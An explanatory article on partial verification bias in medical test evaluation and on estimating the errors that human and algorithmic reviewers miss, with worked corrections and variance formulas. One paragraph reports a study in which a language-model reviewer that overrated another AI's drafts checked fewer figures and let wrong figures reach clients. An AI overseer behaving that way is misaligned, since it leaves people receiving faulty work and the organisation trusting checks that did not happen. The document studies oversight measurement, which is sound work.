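# Partial verification bias and how to estimate the errors that human reviewers of algorithmic flags miss

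## How checking mainly the positive cases distorts a test's measured accuracy

Partial verification bias is an error in a test's measured accuracy. It arises when the chance of receiving a confirming examination depends on the test's result, and evaluators analyse only the cases that received one. Statisticians first worked it out in medicine, where doctors biopsy patients with abnormal scans and send those with normal scans home, so nobody learns how many of the patients sent home were ill. Human review of automated decisions has a similar problem, because people look at the decisions that an algorithm has flagged but rarely go back to the unflagged ones or to those that a reviewer let stand.

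The bias has several names. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, credits the term "work-up bias" to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein. A work-up is the round of examinations that follows a first suspicious result. The term "verification bias" comes from a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes, who also supplied the correction that most later work builds on. Some authors call it "referral bias" or "partial reference bias."

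### What a diagnostic accuracy study measures

In a diagnostic accuracy study, researchers give a group of patients the test under evaluation, called the index test, and then the reference standard, the best available method of finding out whether the disease is present. For many cancers, the reference standard is examining a tissue sample under a microscope. Each patient falls into one of four cells, depending on the two results.

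| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Index test positive** | True positives (TP) | False positives (FP) |
| **Index test negative** | False negatives (FN) | True negatives (TN) |

Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, list the four measures that researchers usually take from such a table:

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of people with the disease whom the test finds.
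- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears.
- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of positive results that are right.
- Negative predictive value = TN / (TN + FN), the share of negative results that are right.

Sensitivity and specificity each use one column of the table, which includes both people who tested positive and people who tested negative. The predictive values each use one row, where everyone has the same test result.

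### Why negative results go unchecked

Sometimes it is physically impossible to perform the reference standard after a negative result. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of PET scans in patients with cancer of the oesophagus. The scan shows possible distant metastases as hotspots, which a surgeon can biopsy. If the scan shows no hotspots, the surgeon has no site to biopsy.

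Risk is another reason that negative cases go unverified. The best method of detecting a blood clot in the lungs is angiography, an invasive examination that can cause serious complications. Doctors now consider it unethical to perform one on a patient who seems unlikely to have a clot and whose blood test for clotting is negative. In other cases, patients or their doctors decide against the examination, or it is temporarily unavailable. Of 1,000 men in a prostate cancer study that de Groot and colleagues describe, 145 met the criterion for an ultrasound examination with biopsy, but 54 of them never had it, for reasons that nobody recorded. Positive cases can therefore go unverified too, though usually at a lower rate. In a study of stress echocardiography (an ultrasound examination of the heart under exertion) that Alonzo reproduces, 50 of the 80 patients with a positive result had angiography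 of their coronary arteries, compared with 28 of the 407 with a negative result.

Cost produces the same pattern even when verification poses no risk to patients. Hospitals and researchers use algorithms to search electronic health records for patients with a given disease, and the reference standard is a clinician reading the full chart. In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) observe that investigators often read the charts of all the patients the algorithm flags, because there are few, but read only some or none of the charts of the far more numerous unflagged patients. They then tend to omit sensitivity from the report or estimate it from a small convenience sample.

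### An example with 500 patients

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes a hypothetical cancer screening programme in which all 500 patients have an imaging test. Those with abnormal images are strongly advised to have a biopsy, and most agree. A few of those with normal images have one anyway.

| Imaging result | Biopsy found disease | Biopsy found no disease | No biopsy | Total |
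|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abnormal** | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| **Normal** | 5 | 35 | 360 | 400 |

An analyst who uses only the 115 patients who had a biopsy gets a sensitivity of 50/55, or 91%, and a specificity of 35/60, or 58%. The test seems to catch nearly every cancer but raise many false alarms.

Those 115 patients don't represent the full 500, because three quarters of the patients with abnormal images had a biopsy, against one tenth of those with normal images. The Begg–Greenes correction assumes that patients without a biopsy had disease as often as biopsied patients with the same imaging result. Under that assumption, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal images had cancer, and so did 50 of the 400 with normal images. Sensitivity falls to 67/117, or 57%, and specificity rises to 350/383, or 91%. The imaging test therefore misses over 40% of cancers and raises few false alarms,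 nearly the opposite of what the results from biopsied patients alone suggested.

Measured sensitivity is too high because the calculation omits most of the missed cancers. These are all in patients with normal images, nine in ten of whom have no biopsy, so 45 of the estimated 50 missed cancers are left out. Measured specificity is too low because the patients the test correctly cleared are in that same group. The analyst sees only 35 of an estimated 350 correct all-clears, but 25 of about 33 false alarms.

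Ratios make the size of the distortion easy to predict. Write v₊ for the share of positive cases that receive the reference standard and v₋ for the share of negative cases. If verification depends on the test result alone, then, apart from chance variation:

measured TP/FN = true TP/FN × (v₊ / v₋)

measured TN/FP = true TN/FP × (v₋ / v₊)

In the example, v₊/v₋ is 75% divided by 10%, or 7.5. The imaging test finds about 1.33 cancers for each one it misses, but among the biopsied patients this ratio is 7.5 times higher, at 10. The test also correctly clears 10.5 healthy people for each false alarm, but among the biopsied patients this ratio is 7.5 times lower, at 1.4. If no negative case is verified, as with the PET scans, measured sensitivity is 100% and measured specificity is zero, however good or bad the test is.

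Bowel cancer screening gives an idea of how large the effect can be. The faecal occult blood test looks for hidden blood in the stool, and many studies of it sent only people with a positive result for colonoscopy. *Verification bias* (O'Sullivan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) cites a meta-analysis that compared those studies with ones free of the problem. Pooled sensitivity was 0.70 in the studies with the bias and 0.36 in those without it, while pooled specificity was 0.88 with the bias and 0.96 without it. The two sets of studies had different patients, so verification may not explain the whole gap. But the ratio of found to missed cancers was higher in the biased studies by a factor of about 4, and the ratio of correct all-clears to false alarms was lower by a factor of about 3, which is roughly the pattern the formulas predict.

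O'Sullivan and colleagues also report an analysis of 31 meta-analyses in which partial verification raised the diagnostic odds ratio by only 10% on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the odds ratio can stay almost the same when sensitivity and specificity are both badly wrong. The ratio is a single figure for accuracy, (TP × TN) / (FP × FN), and the verification rates cancel when the two formulas above are multiplied. In the 500-patient example, the odds ratio is 14 with or without the correction.

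The bias does not always lower measured specificity. The Catalog of Bias' *Partial reference bias* entry cautions that the bias's size and direction are hard to predict in general, and that it can inflate both sensitivity and specificity. Counting every unverified negative as healthy can inflate both, because the missed cases are left out of the sensitivity calculation and wrongly counted as true negatives in the specificity calculation.

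### Why the predictive values can survive

Alonzo uses an example in which everyone's true disease status is known. Of 1,000 people, 100 have the disease, and the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It therefore gives 80 true positives, 90 false positives, 20 false negatives and 810 true negatives. If researchers verify everyone who tests positive but only one tenth of those who test negative, the data will include only 2 of the false negatives and 81 of the true negatives.

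| Measure | Everyone verified | All positives and 10% of negatives verified |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 98% |
| Specificity | 90% | 47% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 47% |
| Negative predictive value | 98% | 98% |

The predictive values do not change because each is calculated from a single row. Verifying one in ten negative cases reduces the counts of false negatives and true negatives by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

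The predictive values are protected only when the test result alone decides who receives the reference standard. As de Groot and colleagues point out, they become biased too once other information about the patient affects the referral. Suppose that, among patients with abnormal images, doctors mainly send those who have also lost weight for biopsy. Cancer will then be more common among the biopsied patients than among all patients with abnormal images, and the positive predictive value will be too high.

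Someone who verifies every positive case and no negative ones knows exactly what share of positive results are correct (the positive predictive value), but learns nothing about how many cases the test missed.

### Prostate cancer below the cut-off

Doctors screen for prostate cancer by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. Cronin and Vickers treat PSA screening as a typical case of partial verification bias, because doctors recommended a biopsy only to men whose level exceeded some threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. That threshold came into wide use in the late 1980s. For years afterwards, most people in the field believed that men below it almost never had prostate cancer, and since hardly any of those men had a biopsy, no evidence emerged to contradict that belief.

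The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial provided the missing biopsies. It tested whether the drug finasteride prevents prostate cancer, and enrolled 18,882 men aged 55 or older who had a PSA of 3.0 or less and a normal rectal examination. The men had both tests every year for seven years, and the investigators recommended a biopsy if PSA rose above 4.0 or the examination was abnormal. At the end, they recommended a biopsy to every man who had not been diagnosed with cancer, whatever his test results.

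In the placebo group, 2,950 men had this final biopsy after seven years without a PSA reading above 4.0 or an abnormal examination. It found cancer in 449 of them, or 15.2%. The share rose steadily with PSA, from 6.6% among men at 0.5 or below to 26.9% among men between 3.1 and 4.0.

Biopsies on both sides of the threshold made it possible to measure sensitivity directly. *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, by Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, reports the results for the 5,587 men in the placebo group who had had at least one biopsy. A cut-off of 4.1 ng/ml had a sensitivity of 20.5% and a specificity of 93.8%. If only men above the cut-off had had biopsies, the measured sensitivity would have been 100%.

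The 20.5% figure needs careful interpretation. The trial excluded men whose PSA was already above 3.0, which probably removed some of the cancers that the test detects most easily. Many of the cancers the test missed might never have caused harm. Only 67 of the 449 were high-grade, meaning that the cells looked aggressive under the microscope. The same cut-off detected about half of the cancers with the most aggressive grades. About 35% of the 8,575 men eligible for the analysis never had a biopsy, so the result also depends on the assumption that they resembled biopsied men with the same recorded characteristics.

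### Three ways for a result to be missing

Statisticians treat the true status of an unverified case as missing data, and they distinguish three mechanisms by what the chance of verification depends on.

Reference standard results are **missing completely at random** when their absence is unrelated to the test result, the patient's other features or the disease itself. *Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies* (Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) mentions a malaria study that lost a few blood samples before anyone could examine them under the microscope. Losses of this kind make the estimates less precise but do not bias them.

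**Missing at random** is a confusing name for a weaker condition, in which the chance of verification depends only on recorded information, such as the test result, and not on the unknown truth. Another study that Naaktgeboren and colleagues cite tested a simple visual inspection for cervical cancer. The researchers gave the reference standard to a random subset of the women whose inspection showed nothing abnormal. Whether such a woman was verified did not depend on whether she had the disease, so the verified women can represent the rest. Pooling all the verified cases would still bias sensitivity and specificity, but a correction can work here because some negatives were verified. Verification in the PET study also depended only on the scan result, but no negatives were verified, so no calculation can recover the missed metastases from its data.

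**Missing not at random** means that the chance of verification depends on the true condition itself, even after accounting for recorded information. Arifin and Yusof give the example of clinicians who withhold verification because of their own judgement about whether the patient has the disease. A doctor may also notice that a patient with a normal scan looks unwell and order a biopsy without recording why. If the 40 biopsied patients with normal images in the 500-patient example were chosen on such hunches, their disease rate of 12.5% is too high for the other 360. If the rate among those 360 is 5% instead, the estimated sensitivity rises from 57% to about 74%.

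The table of 500 patients does not show which rate is right. De Groot and colleagues note that researchers cannot use the data they have to test whether verification depended only on what they recorded, because the test would require the information they are missing.

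## How human review of flagged decisions leaves the same gap in the data

Many organisations let software decide routine cases and have people review some of the results. A benefits office might use one program to calculate payments and another to flag files for a caseworker to read before payment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce the risks of using an AI system, and lists error detection as one way it can work.

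Measuring error detection is harder than requiring it. The European Union's AI Act says that people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of testing whether an organisation complies. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that the overseers had training and that a stop button exists. An empirical test must establish whether the overseers detect wrong outputs, so the auditor also needs to know about the ones they missed, and in daily operation most of those are in files that nobody checked again.

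### Matching the parts of a diagnostic study

| Diagnostic study | Human oversight |
|---|---|
| Patient | Automated decision |
| Condition is present | Decision is wrong |
| Index test | The algorithm's flag, then the reviewer's verdict |
| Positive result | Flagged, then overturned |
| Negative result | Unflagged, or flagged and then upheld |
| Reference standard | Second check, an independent re-examination of the decision |
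| Verified case | Decision that received the second check |
| False negative | Missed error |

The condition is an error in the original automated decision. A wrong decision still counts as wrong after a reviewer overturns it, just as a patient had cancer on the day of the scan even if a surgeon later removed the tumour.

Oversight differs from the studies in the previous section mainly in having two index tests in series, the algorithm and the reviewer. When Tang and colleagues validate an algorithm that searches health records, they need three entries for each patient: the algorithm's output, whether anyone read the chart, and what the chart showed. An organisation studying its own oversight also needs the reviewer's verdict, which exists only for flagged decisions. A wrong decision can therefore be missed because the algorithm never flags it or because a reviewer looks at it and lets it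 stand.

### Three quantities to keep apart

- Sensitivity of the flag = wrong decisions flagged / all wrong decisions
- Sensitivity of the reviewer = wrong decisions overturned / wrong decisions flagged
- System capture rate = wrong decisions overturned / all wrong decisions

The capture rate is the algorithm's sensitivity multiplied by the reviewers' sensitivity, because the number of wrong decisions flagged cancels. This is true even if the algorithm and the reviewers tend to overlook the same kinds of error, since the reviewers' sensitivity is measured only on errors the algorithm has flagged. For the same reason, an organisation can use a reviewer sensitivity measured in a training exercise with planted errors only if those errors are about as hard to spot as the ones the algorithm flags.

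*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates such a system for SNAP, the programme that helps low-income households in the United States buy food. It assumes that an AI tool flags 80% of the errors visible in a case file and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. Together they would correct 64% of the visible errors. The tool can't flag errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. The share of all errors corrected would therefore be below 64%, and if half of the errors were invisible, it would be 32%. The two 80% figures are assumptions, since nobody has yet measured such a tool on SNAP cases.

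The capture rate cannot exceed the flag's sensitivity, however good the reviewers are, and that sensitivity can depend on technical details that few people would think to check. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to the British Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, with eight versions of the set-up. She then applied a hypothetical rule that sends an output to human review if a confidence score is below 0.99. Human coders had already labelled every question, which in effect gave every output a second check, so we can calculate from her figures how many wrong labels the rule would catch.

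In the default set-up, 30.4% of the labels disagreed with the human coding. The rule flagged 36.0% of the outputs, and 16.4% of the unflagged ones were wrong, so the flag found about two thirds of the errors. In another version, which asked the model to reason before answering, 31.5% of the labels were wrong, but the rule flagged only 0.9% of the outputs. Even if every flagged output was wrong, the flag found at most about 3% of the errors. Yorke cautions that in this version the program may have read the score before the model gave its final answer. An organisation could make the same mistake without noticing, because the two versions were almost equally accurate overall.

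### An example with 20,000 decisions

Suppose an agency makes 20,000 automated decisions. An algorithm flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers overturn 240 and uphold 760. The agency then commissions a second check of all 240 overturned decisions, a random 152 of the upheld ones and a random 950 of the 19,000 unflagged ones.

| Group | Decisions | Second checks | Original decision wrong | Original decision right |
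|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged and overturned** | 240 | 240 | 200 | 40 |
| **Flagged and upheld** | 760 | 152 | 8 | 144 |
| **Unflagged** | 19,000 | 950 | 6 | 944 |
| **Total** | 20,000 | 1,342 | 214 | 1,128 |

An analyst who pools the 1,342 checked decisions finds 214 wrong ones, of which reviewers had overturned 200. The capture rate seems to be 200/214, or 93%. By the same method, the flag's sensitivity is 208/214, or 97%, and the reviewers' is 200/208, or 96%.

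The 93% cannot be right for all 20,000 decisions, because that would require the 608 upheld and 18,050 unflagged decisions left out of the second check to contain no errors. The agency chose its samples at random, and about 5% of the upheld decisions in them were wrong, as were 0.6% of the unflagged ones. The unchecked decisions must contain errors at roughly similar rates.

As in the cancer screening example, the calculation leaves out most of the missed errors, because the agency checked only one in five of the upheld decisions and one in twenty of the unflagged ones. The Begg–Greenes correction lowers the capture rate to about 56%. If the agency had checked only its overturned decisions, it would have measured a capture rate of 100%, as with the PET scans.

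### Why the override rate and precision are not enough

Organisations can easily report two other figures. The override rate is the share of flagged decisions that reviewers overturn, here 240/1,000, or 24%. The reviewers' precision is the share of overturned decisions that really were wrong, here 200/240, or 83%. Neither depends on how many errors remain among the upheld and unflagged decisions. If the agency had never checked those two groups, its records would be consistent with any of the following situations, which all have the same override rate and precision.

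| Wrong among 760 upheld | Wrong among 19,000 unflagged | Sensitivity of the flag | Sensitivity of the reviewers | System capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 300 | 0 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| 0 | 1,800 | 10% | 100% | 10% |

In the running example, the corrected sensitivity of the reviewers also comes to 83%, but this is a coincidence.

An override rate can also rise without reviewers getting better at finding errors. The AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this duty may give providers a reason to design systems that encourage overseers to overcorrect. Reviewers who indiscriminately overturned more decisions would raise the override rate and catch some extra errors by luck, but they would also reverse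 many correct decisions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate is not proof of good oversight and recommends reading it alongside qualitative reviews of individual cases.

Measuring precision requires someone to check whether the positive results were right, but precision can be high even when most cases go undetected. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. The model wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the non-remote postings in every subgroup he examined, and when he read the postings that seemed to be false alarms, 86% turned out to be remote. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs, but anyone who checked only the flagged postings would have concluded that the labels were excellent.

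Within the same subgroup, the remote jobs the model missed also paid about 8% more than those it found. Farahat's explanation is that the model recognised remote jobs when a short posting said so at the top, but missed a single mention in a long posting, and long postings tend to be for better-paid jobs. An agency that studies only the errors its reviewers caught may similarly misjudge the ones they missed.

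Complaints and later discoveries can reveal some missed errors, but not a representative sample of them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may not complain because they don't know the procedure or fear that complaining will count against them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record whether a person reviewed each AI-generated research output and which defects later emerged. Such a log would show which outputs went unreviewed, but the defect count would still depend on how thoroughly people looked for defects, unless the company examined a random sample of outputs.

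### Selective labels

Machine-learning researchers call a closely related difficulty the selective labels problem, a term from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, *The Selective Labels Problem*. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and labels are selective when an earlier human decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. In the paper's bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, so a model's predictions about people who stayed in jail can't be checked against an outcome.

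In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), D'Amour describes facing this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made small loans. When loan officers had approved a loan and the model predicted a default, he could look up whether the borrower had repaid. When the officers had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment to look up. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies that faced the same problem in child welfare, hiring, policing, financial auditing, content moderation and other fields.

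Some papers connect this problem directly to the medical one. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes selective labels and verification bias as closely related. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), whose authors work at Meta, applies the connection to automated decisions. It cites both Begg and Greenes and the bail paper for the point that the content removals users appeal cannot represent all removals. It therefore uses successful appeals only to set a minimum on the number of wrongful removals, not to estimate the total.

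Schubert and colleagues also show how badly a model can fail outside the group with labels. They trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs) on emergency patients who had gone on to cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. They scored each model by the probability that it ranked a patient who had the outcome above one who did not; guessing gives 0.5. Among catheterised patients, the models scored between 0.74 and 0.77 at predicting who would need a stent or bypass. They did worse than guessing among patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, scoring between 0.38 and 0.48 at predicting a major cardiac event within 30 days.

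The outcomes in the two groups were different, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But Schubert and colleagues explain why the ranking could reverse. Doctors send a patient with an unremarkable ECG for catheterisation when something else worries them, such as the symptoms. Among catheterised patients, an unremarkable ECG can therefore accompany serious disease, and a model given only ECGs learns to treat it as a warning sign, which it isn't for the remaining patients. In a simulation, the reversal occurred even when the model's risk estimates for tested patients were perfect.

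The same could probably happen to a flagging algorithm trained on reviewers' past verdicts. If reviewers open ordinary-looking files only after someone complains, many of those they open will contain errors, and the algorithm may learn to flag files because they look ordinary.

The conditions for estimating missing outcomes are much the same in the theory of selective labels as in the medical literature. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when a judge or other decision maker may have acted on unrecorded information, the data give only a range of possible answers. A single answer requires the outcomes to be missing at random and every kind of case to have some chance of being observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) adds that standard corrections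 often fail even when the decision makers used only recorded information. If judges detained every defendant of a certain type, there are no released defendants of that type whose outcomes could be used to estimate the missing ones, just as there were no biopsied patients with clear PET scans.

An agency that reviews its own decisions can re-read a random selection of files without changing anyone's decision, whereas courts can't release defendants at random to improve their statistics. If the agency samples from every group, as in the example of 20,000 decisions, each file has a known chance of a second check, and that chance depends only on the flag and the verdict. This sampling ensures that the missing results are missing at random. Applying the Begg–Greenes correction to a flag followed by a human verdict is an inference from the medical method. The arithmetic is the same, but human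 review differs from a laboratory test in ways that could undermine that inference.

### How far the analogy holds

#### Reviewers know that the case was flagged

A laboratory can hide other results from the person who reads a test, but reviewers of flagged decisions know that an algorithm picked out the case, and their beliefs about a case affect how hard they look. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with a language model as the reviewer of drafts written by another AI system. When the reviewer overrated the drafter, a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none otherwise. The reviewer looked up fewer of the underlying figures in those cases, but it corrected the mistake whenever it looked up a figure that exposed it. The experiment used a single model with the costs of checking written into its instructions, so people may respond differently.

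The estimate of the capture rate is still valid when reviewers know about the flag, because it is meant to measure them as they actually work. But their knowledge of the flag limits what an agency can predict from the estimate. If the algorithm began to flag 5,000 decisions instead of 1,000, and most of those decisions were correct, reviewers might become less attentive, and their old sensitivity would no longer apply.

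The second checker should not know about the flag or the verdict. A checker who sees that a colleague upheld a decision may be inclined to agree, which would leave missed errors uncounted. Farahat found a hint of such an effect in his study. A reader's judgement of whether a job was remote varied with pay about three times as steeply when the posting showed the salary as when the salary was hidden, though he calls the difference suggestive, not conclusive. An agency can guard against this by removing the earlier results from the files and mixing all three groups before the checkers see them.

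#### Whether a decision is wrong can be a matter of judgement

People can disagree in good faith about whether a decision was wrong, whereas the presence of a tumour doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In one question in Yorke's data, an MP described a local refuge in financial crisis and asked the Prime Minister to support women facing violence from their partners. The human coders filed it under law and crime. Five versions of the model's set-up gave the same label, and the other three gave social welfare. Langer and colleagues give fairness as a harder case, because it has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once.

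The correction still works if the second checkers apply one written standard to all three groups. The capture rate is then the share of wrong decisions, judged by that standard, that the reviewers overturned. The estimate won't show whether the standard itself is unjust. Agarwal and colleagues accept this limit explicitly, defining a wrongful removal as one that breaks the platform's own policy, as it stood at the time and on the same evidence.

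The choice of standard also affects which errors the agency counts. In a study of notes that AI systems wrote from conversations between doctors and patients, *One note in three* (2026) had a panel try to confirm suspected errors. The panel confirmed 32.2% of the suspected errors in drug doses but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. A dose is either right or wrong, but deciding that a note lacks something requires judging what it should have contained. Some of the gap may exist because the suspected omissions were less likely to be real errors, but a second check that demands firm proof will tend to leave out errors of judgement. If reviewers also miss a larger share of those errors, the estimated capture rate will be too high. Mistakes in the second check, and checkers who are stricter with one group than another, cause more serious problems, which a later section covers.

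#### Correcting a decision can hide what would have happened

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, studied models that alert doctors when a laboratory test's result is too predictable for the test to be worth ordering. If a doctor skips the test, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. The tests that still take place are the ones whose results the model could not predict with confidence. In their simulations, a model judged on those tests alone seemed up to 20% less accurate than it was, which could lead a hospital to abandon a useful model. They recommend withholding a random share of the alerts so that doctors still order some of the predictable tests.

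Whether this affects human oversight depends on what counts as a wrong decision. If a decision is wrong when it breaks the rules on the evidence available at the time, a checker can establish that from the file even after a reviewer has overturned it, as long as the agency keeps the original decision, the evidence and the version of the rules that applied. The second check must exclude new evidence, because a correct refusal does not become an error when the applicant later sends in a missing payslip.

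A second review of randomly selected upheld decisions fails when the correct decision depends on what would have happened later. Suppose a lender counts a refusal as wrong if the applicant would have repaid. If a reviewer overturns the refusal, the lender makes the loan and learns whether the applicant repays. If the reviewer upholds it, a second reader can't tell from the file whether the applicant would have repaid, even if the file was selected at random. To find out, the lender would have to grant some of the refused loans.

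D'Amour points out that nobody can observe what the same loan officer would have decided about the same application without the AI system's help. Similarly, a capture rate of 56% describes the algorithm and the reviewers working together, so it does not show how many errors the reviewers would have found if they had chosen the files themselves.

#### Errors differ in number and in size

One benefit decision can contain several errors, whereas a patient in a diagnostic study either has the disease or does not. Chohlas-Wood assumes that a successful review corrects the flagged error and leaves any others in place. The agency must therefore decide in advance whether to count decisions or individual errors. If it counts decisions, a review that corrects the applicant's wages but misses an error in the rent is recorded as a complete success, even though the payment is still wrong.

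Counting errors also gives a trivial error the same weight as a serious one, although Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by the severity of harm as well as its likelihood. The official SNAP error rate measures the money overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits. An agency can likewise calculate a capture rate by adding up the money at stake in each wrong decision.

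## The Begg–Greenes correction, step by step

The correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 estimates the missing part of the table. The analyst separates the cases that tested positive from those that tested negative, then applies the disease rate among the verified cases in each group to the whole group. She calculates sensitivity and specificity from the completed table, as if every case had received the reference standard.

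### A worked example with 2,688 heart scans

In *The importance of work-up (verification) bias correction*, Cecil, Kosinski and colleagues (1996) applied the method to a thallium scan, which uses a radioactive tracer to show how well blood reaches the heart muscle under stress. The reference standard was coronary angiography, and a patient counted as diseased if it showed an artery narrowed by more than 50%. They excluded people with a known heart attack or an earlier angiogram. Of the remaining 2,688 patients, only 471 had angiography within 90 days of the scan. Arifin and Yusof give the counts.

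| Scan result | Verified, disease present | Verified, disease absent | Not verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| **Negative** | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

Among the 471 verified patients, sensitivity is 195/200, or 97.5%, and specificity is 39/271, or 14.4%. By these figures, the scan detects almost every diseased patient but gives a false alarm for about six in seven healthy ones.

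The correction begins with the disease rate among verified patients in each row. It is 195/427, or 45.7%, for those with a positive scan and 5/44, or 11.4%, for those with a negative scan. Applying these rates to all 1,423 patients with positive scans and 1,265 with negative scans gives about 650 and 144 people with disease. The remaining patients in each row are counted as healthy.

| Scan result | Disease present (estimated) | Disease absent (estimated) | Total |
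|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 650 | 773 | 1,423 |
| **Negative** | 144 | 1,121 | 1,265 |
| **Total** | 794 | 1,894 | 2,688 |

Sensitivity falls to 650/794, or 81.9%, and specificity rises to 1,121/1,894, or 59.2%. The change is large because doctors sent 30% of the patients with positive scans for angiography but only 3.5% of those with negative scans. The predictive values stay at 45.7% and 88.6%, since the method takes them directly from the verified cases. Multiple imputation, covered in the next section, gives similar results on the same data.

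### Deriving the formulas from Bayes' theorem

Write T for the index test result (1 if positive, 0 if negative), D for the true condition (1 if present, 0 if absent) and V for verification (1 if the case received the reference standard, 0 if not). Sensitivity is P(T=1 | D=1), the probability of a positive result in someone with the disease. Let q₁ and q₀ be the disease rates among all positive and all negative cases, and let w₁ and w₀ be the shares of cases that test positive and negative. Bayes' theorem then gives:

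Sensitivity = w₁q₁ / (w₁q₁ + w₀q₀)

Everyone had the index test, so the shares w₁ and w₀ come straight from the full data. The disease rates q₁ and q₀ are harder, because the data show them only for verified cases. A second use of Bayes' theorem connects the rate among verified cases to the rate in the whole group:

P(D=1 | T, V=1) = P(D=1 | T) × P(V=1 | T, D=1) / P(V=1 | T)

Suppose that, among patients with the same test result, those with and without the disease are equally likely to receive the reference standard. Then P(V=1 | T, D=1) equals P(V=1 | T), the two probabilities cancel, and the verified patients have the same disease rate as all patients with that test result. This is the missing-at-random assumption, and it is the only part of the derivation that could be false.

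The formulas then need only counts. Let n₁ be the number of positive cases, s₁ the verified positives with the disease and r₁ the verified positives without it. Let n₀, s₀ and r₀ be the same counts for negative cases, and n the total, n₁ + n₀. The four cells of the completed table are:

- TP = n₁ × s₁ / (s₁ + r₁)
- FP = n₁ × r₁ / (s₁ + r₁)
- FN = n₀ × s₀ / (s₀ + r₀)
- TN = n₀ × r₀ / (s₀ + r₀)

Corrected sensitivity is TP / (TP + FN), and corrected specificity is TN / (TN + FP). Alonzo notes that these are maximum likelihood estimates, the values that make the observed counts most probable.

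### How precise the corrected figures are

The completed table looks as if it held 2,688 results, but 2,217 of them are estimates. An analyst who calculated a margin of error from the completed table in the usual way would make it much too small. The published variance formulas use the number of cases that were really verified. With Se for corrected sensitivity and Sp for corrected specificity, they are:

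Var(Se) = [Se(1 − Se)]² × [n/(n₀n₁) + r₁/(s₁(s₁ + r₁)) + r₀/(s₀(s₀ + r₀))]

Var(Sp) = [Sp(1 − Sp)]² × [n/(n₀n₁) + s₁/(r₁(s₁ + r₁)) + s₀/(r₀(s₀ + r₀))]

Each formula adds three sources of chance variation: the number of patients who test positive, the disease rate among verified positives, and the disease rate among verified negatives. The three terms are variances on a logarithmic scale, and the squared factor in front converts their sum back to the scale of sensitivity or specificity. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

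For the heart scan's sensitivity, the three terms are 0.0015, 0.0028 and 0.1773. The standard error is 6.3 percentage points, which gives an interval from about 69% to 94%. The standard error for specificity is only 1.9 points. Arifin and Yusof also used the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data, and obtained a similar interval for sensitivity, 68% to 93%.

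The last of the three terms makes up 98% of the sum. When most verified negatives are healthy, that term is close to 1/s₀, and here s₀ is 5. The precision of the estimate therefore depends almost entirely on five patients who had a negative scan but turned out to have the disease. Thousands more scans would hardly narrow the interval without more angiography in patients with negative scans.

Cronin and Vickers show the same weakness in their 500-patient example by varying the number of cancers found among the 40 biopsied patients with normal images. Corrected sensitivity is 77% with two such cancers, 87% with one and 100% with none. They also describe a study of a human papillomavirus test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% after verifying only 122 of its 435 participants and finding no false negatives. One false negative would have lowered the figure to 70%. The variance formula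 can't quantify this uncertainty when s₀ is zero, because it divides by s₀.

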